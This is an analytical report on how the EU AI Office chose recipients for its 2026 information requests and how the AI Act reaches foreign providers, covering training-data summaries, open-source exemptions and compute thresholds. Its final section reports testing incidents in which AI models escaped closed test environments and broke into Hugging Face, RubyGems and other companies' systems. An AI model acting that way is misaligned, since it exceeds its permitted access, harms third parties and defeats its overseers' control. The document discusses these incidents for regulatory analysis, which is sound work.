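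A filing that mentioned the AI Office and gave a date in August would be strong evidence, but a general reference to questions from regulators would not, because other regulators were also asking questions. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relays. Euronews published its story about the European requests the same day, which makes the two inquiries easy to confuse.

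The case for disclosure would be stronger if the Commission opened formal proceedings, because a fine would then be more likely. For a private company, an information request or even formal proceedings might not lead to a public filing.

### What a representative of AI providers has disclosed

Andreas Mätzler's article of 2 December comes closest to an account from the recipients' side. He writes as a representative of model providers and says his firm saw "firsthand" how cooperative the AI Office was before August. But he found the August letter less simple than its title suggested.

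Mätzler names no recipient, and a lawyer would not normally name a client in this position. But if he learned about the letters from his own clients, the August recipients probably included at least one foreign developer without a large European operation. The Act requires an authorised representative only for providers established outside the EU. A large American company usually has a European subsidiary that can take on the role, while a smaller foreign developer is more likely to hire an outside firm such as his. This is only a plausible inference, because he does not say how he learned about the letters.

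He described the letters as including additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, which implies that other recipients had no such models. Coverage that mentions only the leading laboratories is therefore probably misleading about the August round. Some of the companies may be little known outside the industry.

Mätzler's firm sells representation, so he has a reason to emphasise the appointment of a representative among the steps that the AI Office expected. His article is therefore more reliable on the letters' name and structure than on how much the AI Office cares about representatives. Any of the more than 30 recipients could easily spot a false statement about the name or structure, and it would damage his standing with the companies he wants as clients.

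## How the recipients were chosen

Virkkunen gave separate selection criteria for the copyright and safety requests when she announced them on 26 August. According to Euractiv, the AI Office sent copyright requests to developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. It sent safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to those it had been in very close dialogue with over the previous months.

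Outsiders can check only whether a summary is online, because unanswered emails and private dialogues are usually not public. The public record is therefore a better guide to the copyright requests than to the safety requests.

Even the copyright criterion is ambiguous. Virkkunen did not say whether one missing summary was enough if a developer had published others, or whether a vague, half-empty summary counted as published. A close dialogue with the AI Office about safety probably did not exempt a company from the copyright questions, because the European Commission's FAQ describes the compliance dialogues as being about systemic risks.

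### Who signed the Code of Practice

Virkkunen's criteria don't mention the Code of Practice, but signing it is some indication that a company was already talking to the AI Office. According to the Commission's FAQ, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. The table uses the list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

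| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, Writer, Bria AI, Pleias, Linagora, Domyn, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Adobe, Midjourney, and all the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent |

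The list of signatories has become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, which now has 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had announced the day before that it would sign one chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

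The Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to report how they intend to comply, and its guidance on submitting documents includes a channel for these reports. A developer that had neither signed nor sent a report would have given the AI Office very little information about its compliance.

The Commission had also told companies in 2025 that it would treat them differently depending on how much they cooperated. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, said the AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged and proportionate approach". The Commission encouraged providers to contact the Office if they wanted this treatment. Non-signatories could expect more demands for access to their models, as well as the extra requests for information. Virkkunen's criteria seem to apply that policy, with more emphasis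 on contact with the AI Office than on the signature.

### Which companies have published training-content summaries

The AI Office's template requires a provider to state what types of data it used and roughly how much, list the datasets it took from others, and disclose any use of its customers' data. The provider must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, measured by the amount of data, or the top 5% if it is a small or medium-sized company, according to PYMNTS.

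In the first months almost no large company filled it in. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. All three had signed the Code, yet Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, found only a sentence or a short paragraph about the training data for each. Warso and Keller suspected each company was waiting for another to go first. They also thought the companies might not want to show how similar their training data was.

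Small developers did better. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web for summaries and had found four by 20 January 2026, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish group SpeakLeash and the image-model developer Bria AI. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi model that resembled the template but did not mention the Act. They wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that only the Phi document failed, and argued that well-funded laboratories could surely do what small open-source teams had done.

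An AI Office official said much the same in March 2026. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the summary. The official wanted companies to be more proactive even though the Office could not yet enforce the rules. Bertuzzi names no company, but the report shows that the Office was already dissatisfied with large providers over the summary five months before it sent the letters.

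Providers published training-data summaries faster as enforcement approached. Some time before August, Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The providers by then included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the template. All three had published summaries by 7 August 2026, when the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin reported its own count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

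AIAL's count is the best account of what was public just before the letters went out. AIAL had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more models should have had one. Most were poor, and the average grades were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version. No provider had listed the websites it had crawled itself. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL could not tell why.

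By late 2026, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one. About two-thirds of models had a summary on both dates. Microsoft accounted for 20 of the 80 summaries, including several for old Phi models that did not need one yet. The tracker's figures for ten developers follow.

| Provider | Code of Practice | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one |
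|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | 2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 7 | 4 |
| IBM | Signed | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral | Signed | 5 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Signed | 20 | 1 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | Not signed | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | 0 | 0 |

Signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a company has published summaries. Meta rejected the Code but has published three, while AIAL could find none from IBM, which signed it.

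The last column should be read with care, though. All 46 models come from 13 companies that signed the Code, probably because the researchers checked signatories' models first. Alibaba has a zero in that column, but AIAL had named it in August among Chinese companies with recent models and no summary. Google's 14 may be too high, because Google publishes one document for a whole family of models and AIAL does not always accept that the document covers every model in the family.

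In early August, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance now have summaries online too. A letter from the AI Office or the start of enforcement on 2 August may have prompted them to publish, or AIAL may have missed summaries that were already online.

These lists can also be compared with the more than 30 companies that, according to Euractiv, received copyright questions. AIAL could find no summary from four signatories (Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow and Writer). Another eight developers, all Chinese, had none in early August (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi). That makes 12 candidates, assuming all of them had placed a recent model on the EU market. If one missing summary was enough, the total rises to 21, because nine other signatories have published summaries for only some of their models.

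Both figures are below 30, so if Euractiv's figure is right, the AI Office probably also wrote to companies that AIAL had not examined, or to companies that had published a summary but ignored its questions. No one could have reconstructed the whole list from the public record in August.

### Why a missing summary is not always a breach

Article 111(3) gives providers until August 2027 to meet all their duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including the safety duties for models with systemic risk.

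The cut-off applies to each model separately. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it, so the company had no extra time for that model, even though it already sold earlier ones. The models that Epoch AI had counted by July 2025 did not need a summary in August 2026 if they were already on the EU market. For this criterion, the AI Office was therefore choosing among developers that had released a new model between the cut-off and August 2026.

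It is harder to tell which deadline applies to a new version of an old model. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, neither model has to comply until 2027 if both the original and the modified version were on the market before the cut-off, and both must comply at once if both came later. But a provider that updated an old model after the cut-off, for example in October 2025, could argue that it was still the same model and had until 2027. Early in 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under the immediate duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

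Maynard thought that most of the companies without a summary were relying on the transition rule's later deadline in 2027, but this is unconvincing for the largest of them. Mistral had released its 3-series models about four months after the cut-off, and Anthropic's flagship when Maynard wrote, Fable 5, was newer still. AIAL's count is more useful here because it left out models with the 2027 deadline, so AIAL considered all 20 of the summaries missing in August overdue.

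### What the criteria predict for three invented providers

Suppose that the AI Office had three providers in front of it on 24 August 2026.

Brightwell has signed the whole Code. It trained its only model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, released it in February 2026, and published a summary. Its safety staff talk to the AI Office every few weeks.

Corvane has not signed. It released a model in March 2026 that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, published no summary, and never replied when the AI Office wrote to it informally.

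Oldmere has not signed either. Its only model has been on the EU market since May 2025 and took 10^24 FLOP to train. Oldmere has no summary, but it answered the AI Office's one informal email about copyright.

| Provider | Copyright request | Safety request |
|---|---|---|
| Brightwell | No, unless it ignored informal copyright questions | No, because it is in close dialogue |
| Corvane | Yes, on both grounds | Likely, because its model is above 10^25 FLOP and there is no dialogue |
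| Oldmere | Possible on a literal reading, but its summary is not due until August 2027 | No, because its model is below the threshold |

Corvane probably received the general letter with the additional Article 55 safety questions that Mätzler describes. The safety questions are only likely, because Virkkunen said only that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests.

The criterion and the law differ in Oldmere's case. Virkkunen's criterion, as Euractiv reports it, covers any developer that has not published the form. An official who checked the model's release date would probably have left Oldmere out, or asked only for confirmation of the date. If Oldmere had ignored the informal email, it would have met the other copyright condition, and its model's age would have helped it less.

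If Brightwell had released three models and published a summary for only one, the prediction would depend on how the AI Office treats partial publication. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are in that position, according to AIAL's tracker. Corvane would probably have received only the copyright questions if its model had taken 10^24 FLOP to train.

When applied to real companies, this method can identify those that may have received a request, but it can't confirm that they did. IBM, for example, appears to meet the copyright criterion. But AIAL says that summaries are very difficult to find, so IBM may have published one that the researchers missed. It may also have privately given the AI Office an explanation, or the Office may have left it for a later round. A company with a complete set of summaries may still have received a request because it had not answered an email.

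Under the stricter reading, a single missing summary was enough to prompt a copyright request. If so, OpenAI should have received one in August, because AIAL could find no summary for GPT-5.6 Sol on 7 August. No such request has been reported. The AI Office may have overlooked single gaps, accepted the summary for Luna as covering both models, or sent OpenAI a copyright request that nobody has reported.

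### Whether it was right to start with the companies that did not answer

The AI Office's approach makes practical sense. In June, just over 40 of its more than 140 staff worked in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. With so few staff, the Office learns most by writing to companies it knows little about, since a company that has already explained its security measures would largely send the same material again.

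The approach also gives companies a reason to cooperate. If the AI Office sent every developer a formal request regardless of what they had volunteered, developers would have less reason to answer its informal inquiries.

This case is convincing for copyright. A company that released a model in 2026 without a summary appears to have breached a simple duty, and if it also ignored a polite question, the Office had little choice but to send a formal request. A provider that has published nothing is also a more obvious place to start than one with a C grade. Blankvoort and colleagues wanted the Commission to concentrate on the largest companies, but most of these had published something by August.

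The choice of recipients for the safety requests is harder to defend. The companies in close dialogue probably included some that make the most capable models, so the developers with the greatest potential to cause harm may have been the ones answering voluntarily, since a company can decline a question in a compliance dialogue without risking a fine.

The informal approach had not always worked. In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. In July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arose.

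Outsiders also cannot see what happens in dialogue. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before the news became public, so the dialogue had worked in one sense. But Benifei could not see that, and no outsider could judge whether the Commission had asked difficult questions.

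Maria Federica Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that providers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible. This is a fair criticism of supervision by dialogue, but it applies almost as much to formal requests. If the AI Office asks for a company's safety documents, it will receive documents written around the company's own definitions, whether or not the company was legally obliged to send them, so the Office would have to ask about the choices themselves.

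The AI Office has ways to check what a company tells it in a dialogue. Mätzler notes that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Employees or customers can use these to contradict a provider's account.

Being in dialogue did not spare companies a formal request for long either, if OpenAI and Anthropic did receive theirs about six weeks after the first round. That is roughly how a staged approach should work. But both companies had disclosed serious incidents by the end of July, so the Office already had specific questions to ask when its powers took effect. It could have sent each of them a short formal request in August, limited to the incidents, without ending the dialogue. This would have taken little extra work, and the companies would have been legally required to answer from the start.

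## What the law says about providers based outside the EU

A company that has placed a general-purpose AI model on the EU market can receive an information request even if it has no office, employee or server in the EU. Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers such providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" or outside it. Lawmakers amended other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but did not change this paragraph, according to the marked-up text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*.

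### Why use of a model's output in the EU is not enough

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act applies to companies that provide AI systems, and to organisations that use them, when somebody in the EU uses the system's output. Some advisers describe this test more broadly, as applying to any AI, but it covers only AI systems and does not mention models.

The law firm Freshfields distinguishes between the two tests in its guide to the Act. Prighter, the representation firm that Mätzler founded, does not distinguish between them on its page for model providers, which states, "If your AI's output is used in the EU, the Act applies". That is too broad for a company that only develops models. Prighter sells compliance services, so a broad test suits its business.

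Suppose a consultancy in Singapore uses a local developer's model to write a report for a client in Madrid. The Act can apply to the consultancy under the output test, because its client uses the output in the EU. The developer has not offered its model to anyone in Europe, and the report alone does not make it a provider there, so the AI Office would have no basis for sending the developer an information request.

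### What counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market, which cover almost every way a developer can get a model to a customer.

A developer can place a model on the EU market by letting customers there use it through a programming interface, which sends their text to a model running on the developer's computers. Those computers can be outside the EU, for example in California or Hangzhou. Offering the model through a cloud service or copying it onto a customer's own machines also counts as placing it on the market.

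A developer can also place a model on the EU market by uploading its weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them. The developer is then the provider, not the company that hosts the repository. If a Chinese laboratory posts its weights on Hugging Face, the laboratory has to publish the summary of the model's training content.

A developer also places a model on the market by building it into a product, such as a chatbot on a website or an app in European app stores. Even if the developer never offers the model separately, the duties for models apply alongside any duties for the finished product.

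The first eight examples in the final guidelines are tied to the EU market, but the ninth is less clear. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, describes every example as tied to that market. The ninth concerns a model that a company uses only internally, for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It does not specify where the third parties have to be. The Commission presumably means customers in the EU, since Article 2 requires placement on the EU market. If the Singapore developer had used its own model to write the Madrid report, this example could make it a provider.

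In most cases, though, the AI Office can establish without the company's help that a model has been placed on the EU market. An official in Brussels only has to download the weights or open the app.

### When a developer keeps its model out of the EU

A model can reach the EU even if its developer never offered it there. For example, a developer in Shenzhen might license its model to a company in Seoul, which uses it to build an app and sells the app in France. Under the guidelines, the model counts as placed on the EU market once the app is on sale there, and the Shenzhen developer counts as its provider.

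The developer can avoid this by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products intended for the European market. If the Seoul company sells the app in France despite that exclusion, it becomes the model's provider. It would have to provide a copyright policy and a training-content summary for a model it did not train, and it might have no way of finding out what the training data was.

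The guidelines may go further here than the Act. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making the model available on the EU market, and the Shenzhen developer made it available only in South Korea. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, say that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own product, but they do not say this about somebody else's product. The Commission reasons that all models used in the EU should comply, which is a sensible aim, but a developer could argue in court that the text does not support it.

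It is also uncertain what counts as a clear exclusion for downloadable weights. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, released in 2024, stated that it did not apply in the EU, yet anyone in Europe could download the files. The guidelines do not specify whether such a licence term is enough. A developer that also blocked downloads from European addresses would have a much stronger case that it had excluded the EU.

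### The authorised representative, and companies that have none

EU law often requires foreign companies to have a contact inside the EU. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, cites the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the rules on medical devices as examples. Article 54 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before they place a model on the market.

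According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to assess compliance, when the Office makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

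The AI Office may address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". It can therefore send a request for a Chinese company to the company's representative in Vienna or Dublin, for example.

If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Taken literally, this would apply to a provider whose training-content summary is overdue. The representative would have to report the overdue summary to the AI Office, and the provider, left without a representative, would also be in breach of Article 54. In practice, a representative would probably press its client to publish the summary before giving up the contract. Article 101 provides for fines on providers and does not mention representatives, so the provider carries the financial risk.

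A company cannot escape a request by failing to appoint a representative. The words "in addition to" mean that the AI Office can always write to the provider, and Article 91 requires the provider to answer. The Office could send the request to the company's head office by courier or email. Unless the open-source exemption applies, failing to appoint a representative would be a separate breach, and the Commission could order the company to correct it and could also fine the company.

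Information requests are hard to enforce in practice against a company outside the EU. If the company ignored a request, the Commission would want proof that it had arrived, because a fine requires intent or negligence. A receipt from the company's representative would provide that proof, but an unanswered email to a general address might not. EU officials also have no power to search an office in Hangzhou or collect a fine there. If the company has no European assets, their leverage comes mainly from its wish to keep offering the model in the EU.

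### Copyright duties for models trained abroad

Most large models on the European market come from companies that train them elsewhere, often under more permissive copyright rules. *Recital 106* of the Act, on the European Commission's website, says that any provider placing a model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever the copying for training took place. This is meant to keep competition fair, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by applying "lower copyright standards".

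Critics object that this exports EU copyright law. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, makes the case in detail in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). He borrows the scholar Alexander Peukert's example of a company that does all its training in Japan and then offers the model in the EU. Copyright is territorial, so Japanese law governs copies made in Japan, and it allows training that EU law would not because it does not give rightsholders the same opt-out. The copying ends before the model reaches the EU, and offering a finished model is a legally separate act. On this view, the EU opt-out rules never applied to the training, so the company did not have to comply with them.

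Quintais adds that a recital cannot fill the gap, because recitals explain a law but do not create duties. Article 53, the binding provision, requires a policy to comply with "Union law" on copyright and says nothing about training abroad. *All AIs on the EU* (2025), an article published by the Copyright Society, points out the same mismatch between the recital and the article. Meta and Google supported the research project behind Quintais's paper, and both would benefit from his conclusion. He discloses the support and says he worked independently, and readers can check his argument against the text of the Act.

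Defenders of the recital treat it as a condition for entering the market. Quintais attributes this view to Giuseppe Abbamonte, who derives it from Article 2(1)(a). A toy made abroad must meet European safety rules to be sold in the EU, and a model trained abroad could likewise have to meet European copyright standards. Peukert discusses a compromise under which the duty would apply only if the developer had copied from websites on servers in the EU. This would be hard to apply because large websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, and it may be impossible to tell which server the developer's software copied from.

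The market-entry reading seems more persuasive than Quintais allows. Article 53 specifically requires the policy to identify and respect opt-outs, and it sets no geographical limit on that requirement. The recital can therefore be read as explaining the article, as recitals are meant to do. This reading would not make the training in Japan a copyright infringement. Quintais says that ignoring the recital would at most breach the AI Act, so the provider would face an administrative fine, not a rightsholder's claim for damages. But his reading is also possible, since EU law does not regulate copying in Japan, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

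The objection is stronger as a description of what would happen in practice. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world and cannot remove European works from it afterwards for European customers. If the developer wants to sell in the EU, it has to respect European opt-outs from the start, so the rule affects training in Japan, the United States and China.

The European Parliament wants to go further, but its resolution does not change the law. The legal affairs committee's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) says that EU copyright rules need to apply to every AI provider active in the EU, regardless of where it trains its models. Parliament adopted the resolution in March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the summary in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that Parliament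 called for the territorial principle to be adapted and describes this as a fundamental shift, which suggests that current copyright law does not reach training abroad.

The AI Office can ask about copyright whichever reading is right, because every provider must have a copyright policy. A Chinese developer could reply that its policy does not cover training in China, and the legal dispute would then be over whether it has to. This argument is much weaker for the training-content summary. In an earlier blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, Quintais noted that the recital's wording on foreign training refers only to the copyright policy. The summary describes what went into a model that is on sale in the EU, and a provider can publish it without accepting that EU copyright law governed the training.

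### What the open-source exemption covers

Several leading Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download, so the exemption for open-source models matters a great deal to them. It removes the duty to appoint an authorised representative, as well as the two documentation duties in Article 53.

A Chinese laboratory with an open model and no European office may lawfully have no representative or other contact in the EU. The AI Office would then have to write to it in China. The laboratory would have to answer the Office's questions, though it would have no ready-made documentation to send back.

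To grant the exemption, the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users, do not qualify, even if the company calls its model open. A developer may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. A licence that excludes European users would also fail this test, though a developer that had actually kept its model out of the EU would not need the exemption.

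The model must also be free, though its developer may sell optional services alongside it, including premium versions with extra features. A company that publishes its model's weights and charges for access through its own interface can still qualify, because nobody has to pay to use the model.

The guidelines also treat a model as monetised if people have to hand over personal data to use it, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. A model offered through a free chatbot app that collects users' data could count as monetised if the app were the only way to reach it. If the same weights can be downloaded without registration, the developer can argue that nobody has to use the app.

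An open-source licence does not excuse a provider from answering a copyright request from the AI Office, because the exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-content summary. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so whether it applies depends partly on how much compute the developer used to train the model.

### Estimating the compute of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how these rules work together. The first step is to estimate its training compute. For large language models the guidelines offer an approximation:

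C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of floating-point operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model learns from. The factor of six is there because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it.

The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but about 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the estimate is:

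6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The guidelines' more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which supports using only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold for systemic risk, but would count arithmetic that the computers never did.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If each chip had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and ran at half that speed, as the guidelines assume in an example with similar chips, the total is about 5 × 10^24 operations. The two estimates differ by half, but both are far above 10^23 and clearly below 10^25.

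DeepSeek-V3 is therefore a general-purpose model, and the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk. Computing used for private synthetic data could raise the total, but it would have to be twice that of the main training run to bring the first estimate up to the threshold.

GLM-5, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in February 2026, is a newer example. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and two-thirds of the threshold. This estimate leaves out the later trial-and-error training that developers use to improve reasoning, which also counts. If that training and any private synthetic data added about 50% more computing, GLM-5 would exceed the threshold.

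| Duty | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | GLM-5 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | Exempt if the licence qualifies | Exempt |
| Authorised representative | Exempt if the licence qualifies | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Due by 2 August 2027 | Already due |
| Training-content summary | Due by 2 August 2027 | Already due |
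| Safety duties under Article 55 | None, unless the Commission designates the model | None, unless the full total exceeds 10^25 or the Commission designates the model |

The table assumes that both models were on the EU market from their release. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 prohibited some uses, including military ones, so someone could dispute whether it was fully open. GLM-5 has the MIT licence, which doesn't list any prohibited uses.

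Designation is a real possibility for efficient Chinese models. Regnier said in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities "with less compute". Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, which reported his statement, described it as highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek. A designated model would lose the open-source exemption, and its provider would need a representative, full documentation and the Article 55 safety measures.

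Without a designation, a Chinese developer whose models all resembled these two should have received at most copyright questions in August. The AI Office could still have asked how much compute the developer had used, because only a provider's own records reliably show whether a model is above the threshold.

### Conflicts with Chinese and American law

A Chinese company that answers an information request from the AI Office may break Chinese law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In Chinese usage, "law enforcement" normally includes the work of administrative regulators, so the article probably covers the AI Office. The law defines data as any record of information, which would clearly include training logs on a server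 in Beijing.

A company can more safely answer by pointing the AI Office to material it has already published, such as a training-content summary or technical reports, because this is not handing data to an authority in the same sense. Internal security procedures or records of copyright opt-outs are more difficult, because the company would be sending them specifically to a foreign regulator.

The representative could reduce the conflict with Chinese law. Article 54 requires the representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the AI Office. That copy might already be in Europe when a request arrived, so a company could argue that it was not supplying data stored in China. Chinese authorities might see this as evading their law. Open-source developers would not have this option because they need neither the documentation nor a representative.

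Chinese developers have reason to be careful about replying to the AI Office. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a Chinese regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. A company under investigation for letting data leave the country would probably want approval before sending more. But Anthropic is a foreign company, not a foreign authority, so the case does not show how China would treat a reply to the AI Office.

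The AI Act makes no exception for a company that foreign law prevents from answering. A company that refused in order to obey Chinese law would find it hard to deny that it refused intentionally. It could ask for more time to seek Chinese approval, and the Commission would have to take the circumstances into account when setting a fine. It would be sensible for the company to send, by the deadline, whatever is already public or stored outside China, and to say exactly what is waiting for approval.

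American companies have no general law like Article 36 to cite. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." OpenAI and Google did not challenge the EU's jurisdiction in their comments for the article. OpenAI said it had worked closely with the Commission, and Google said it was committed to meeting all applicable rules.

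The American objections come mainly from the government and concern whether the EU should have such rules at all. Vice-President JD Vance has described the European approach as restrictive and paralysing, according to Pinsent Masons. President Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Neither the criticism nor the threat gives a company a legal reason to ignore a request, but the threat could make the Commission more reluctant to fine a company that ignores one.

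A true legal conflict could arise if the US government restricted the export of a model or of technical information about it. The Next Web reports that the White House is also asserting control over who gets access to the most advanced models. An American company might then need its government's permission to let European officials examine the weights. Ordinary questions about copyright or security policies would be much less likely to cause such a conflict, so it is a bigger obstacle to model evaluations than to information requests.

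## Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

The requests that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received in October concern incidents during model testing. Both companies are American, and some of the models were not yet on sale anywhere. The AI Act clearly applies to a foreign company that sells models in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to a test in that company's laboratory.

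### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. The attack also affected customers in the EU, according to the Euronews report that Bot Mutiny relays. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials said the next day that both developers had told the Commission before they told the public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The officials' statement covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not show when Meta told the Commission.

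Two more OpenAI incidents became public in September. Its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki over two months, and in May its models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, but a spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had sent no report about RubyGems. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

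### What Article 2(8) excludes

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for its first use in the EU, either to a customer or for the provider's own use. The exclusion lets developers experiment without first meeting the rules for a product they may never sell.

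The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. A company that meant to keep its model in a closed environment was not running that kind of test, even though the model escaped and acted on real systems. If the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the model or system falls under Article 2(1), which generally requires the provider to have released it in the EU or put it to use there.

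Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, thinks the exclusion covers the incidents. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer put an agent into service when it escaped during development.

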